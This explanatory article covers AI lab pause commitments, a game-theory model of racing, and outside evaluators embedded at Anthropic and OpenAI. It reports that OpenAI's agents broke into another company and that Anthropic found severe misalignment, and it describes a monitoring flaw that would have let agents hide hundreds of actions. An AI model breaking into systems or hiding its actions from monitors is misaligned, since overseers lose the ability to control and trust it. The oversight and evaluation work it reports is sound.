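Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Outsiders had no way to overrule that judgement. Anthropic later admitted that its own pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

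Outside pressure may have had more effect on what the companies disclosed. Anthropic began looking for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it published a detailed account of its earlier training problems weeks after the incidents made headlines. Without that attention, it might have fixed the problems and said much less about them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up with their capabilities. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

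OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). The case for such exceptions is that a careful company does not improve safety by falling behind a careless one, and loses its influence over how the industry develops. But the exceptions apply when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

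Anthropic paused some training a few months after dropping the pledge, so it did not need the pledge to make a short, partial stop after an accident. A long pause would cost far more, and managers might have to justify it to investors before anything had gone wrong. A firm commitment like the one Anthropic gave up would matter most in that situation.

### Why it is hard to slow down alone

In this example, two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause a dangerous line of research. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better for the company, and A's result is listed first.

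| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if they both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios describes the labs' situation in those terms.

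Yet OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work without a deal. The table can explain this if we subtract L, the loss a company expects from its own next accident, from the value of continuing. Continuing is then worth 5 − L if the rival pauses and 1 − L if it does not, so pausing is better in both cases once L exceeds 2. OpenAI's L presumably jumped when its agents broke into another company, and fell again as OpenAI repaired its systems. On this account, a company pauses after its own accident and restarts once it has reduced the risk to itself.

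L includes only the harm that the company expects to bear. Suppose that in an accident the company would lose 1 point and everyone else would lose 20. The company would still continue, because it counts only its own loss. This is the main argument for a common rule. A fine of more than 2 points on any company that continued would make pausing the better choice for both, even if neither feared an accident. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the fine would have to exceed 4 points. A rule could also let somebody outside the companies decide when the danger had passed.

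Real companies face larger stakes and more than one rival. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a long pause would hurt many people who don't own an AI company. It also reports a fear that American laboratories would lose the lead to China if they slowed down alone. A rule that bound only American companies would keep American rivals from gaining an advantage during a pause, but not Chinese ones. Some managers may also doubt that the research is dangerous, in which case they would not value a joint pause at 3.

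Anthropic similarly distinguishes decisions inside one company from pacing across the industry, which it says needs government involvement. It wants "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Verification matters because one company will not pause if another can secretly carry on. Outside evaluators working in both companies could make cheating harder to hide, if they could see the relevant work and report what they found.

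### What evaluators have been able to see

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. METR's David Rein did a small version of this at Anthropic in the spring. According to METR (2026), he spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk assessment.

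METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and their company-issued laptops never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. The Insider reports that the system was meant to cover only 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent activity on OpenAI's stronger models.

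The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so, so readers could not judge how much was missing.

METR and Redwood's separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack met other obstacles. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI redacted non-public information, and that the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. The investigators stood by their findings and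 praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that concern about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions.

That worry seriously limits their independence. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but donors cannot give it access to developers' computers. Companies can stop inviting an evaluator, which gives it a reason to be tactful even when it is honest. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and it calls for clearer standards on what they must disclose.

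### Who decides what the public reads?

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

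The companies reasonably fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, since METR works with both of them. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic improved its terms soon afterwards, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic keeps model architectures, customer data and legally privileged material off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

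Few evaluators have such terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators and decides who moves up. Those in the lowest tier do narrowly defined work and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, is in this tier. The second tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval. The third, which includes METR, adds employee-like access.

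On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that political pressure forced the company to sign, but it quotes a weaker statement from OpenAI, that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House accord. California's lawsuit is unlikely to have caused the agreements, since it came the same day and OpenAI had already said in October that it would soon announce more outside collaborations.

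Apollo's agreement gives a team of six about four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may redact evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo can question only employees whom OpenAI has selected. Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

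In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The terms reported for Apollo do fall short of that, but METR has more freedom in one of its two assessments at OpenAI, where it can choose what dangerous behaviour to look for and how to test for it.

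All these arrangements give outsiders more information than they had in July. The evaluators' right to that information comes from contracts with the companies they assess, and OpenAI and Anthropic still decide whether a finding justifies a pause. Transluce plans to examine part of that decision in 2027 by studying how OpenAI uses safety tests to judge whether a model is ready for release.
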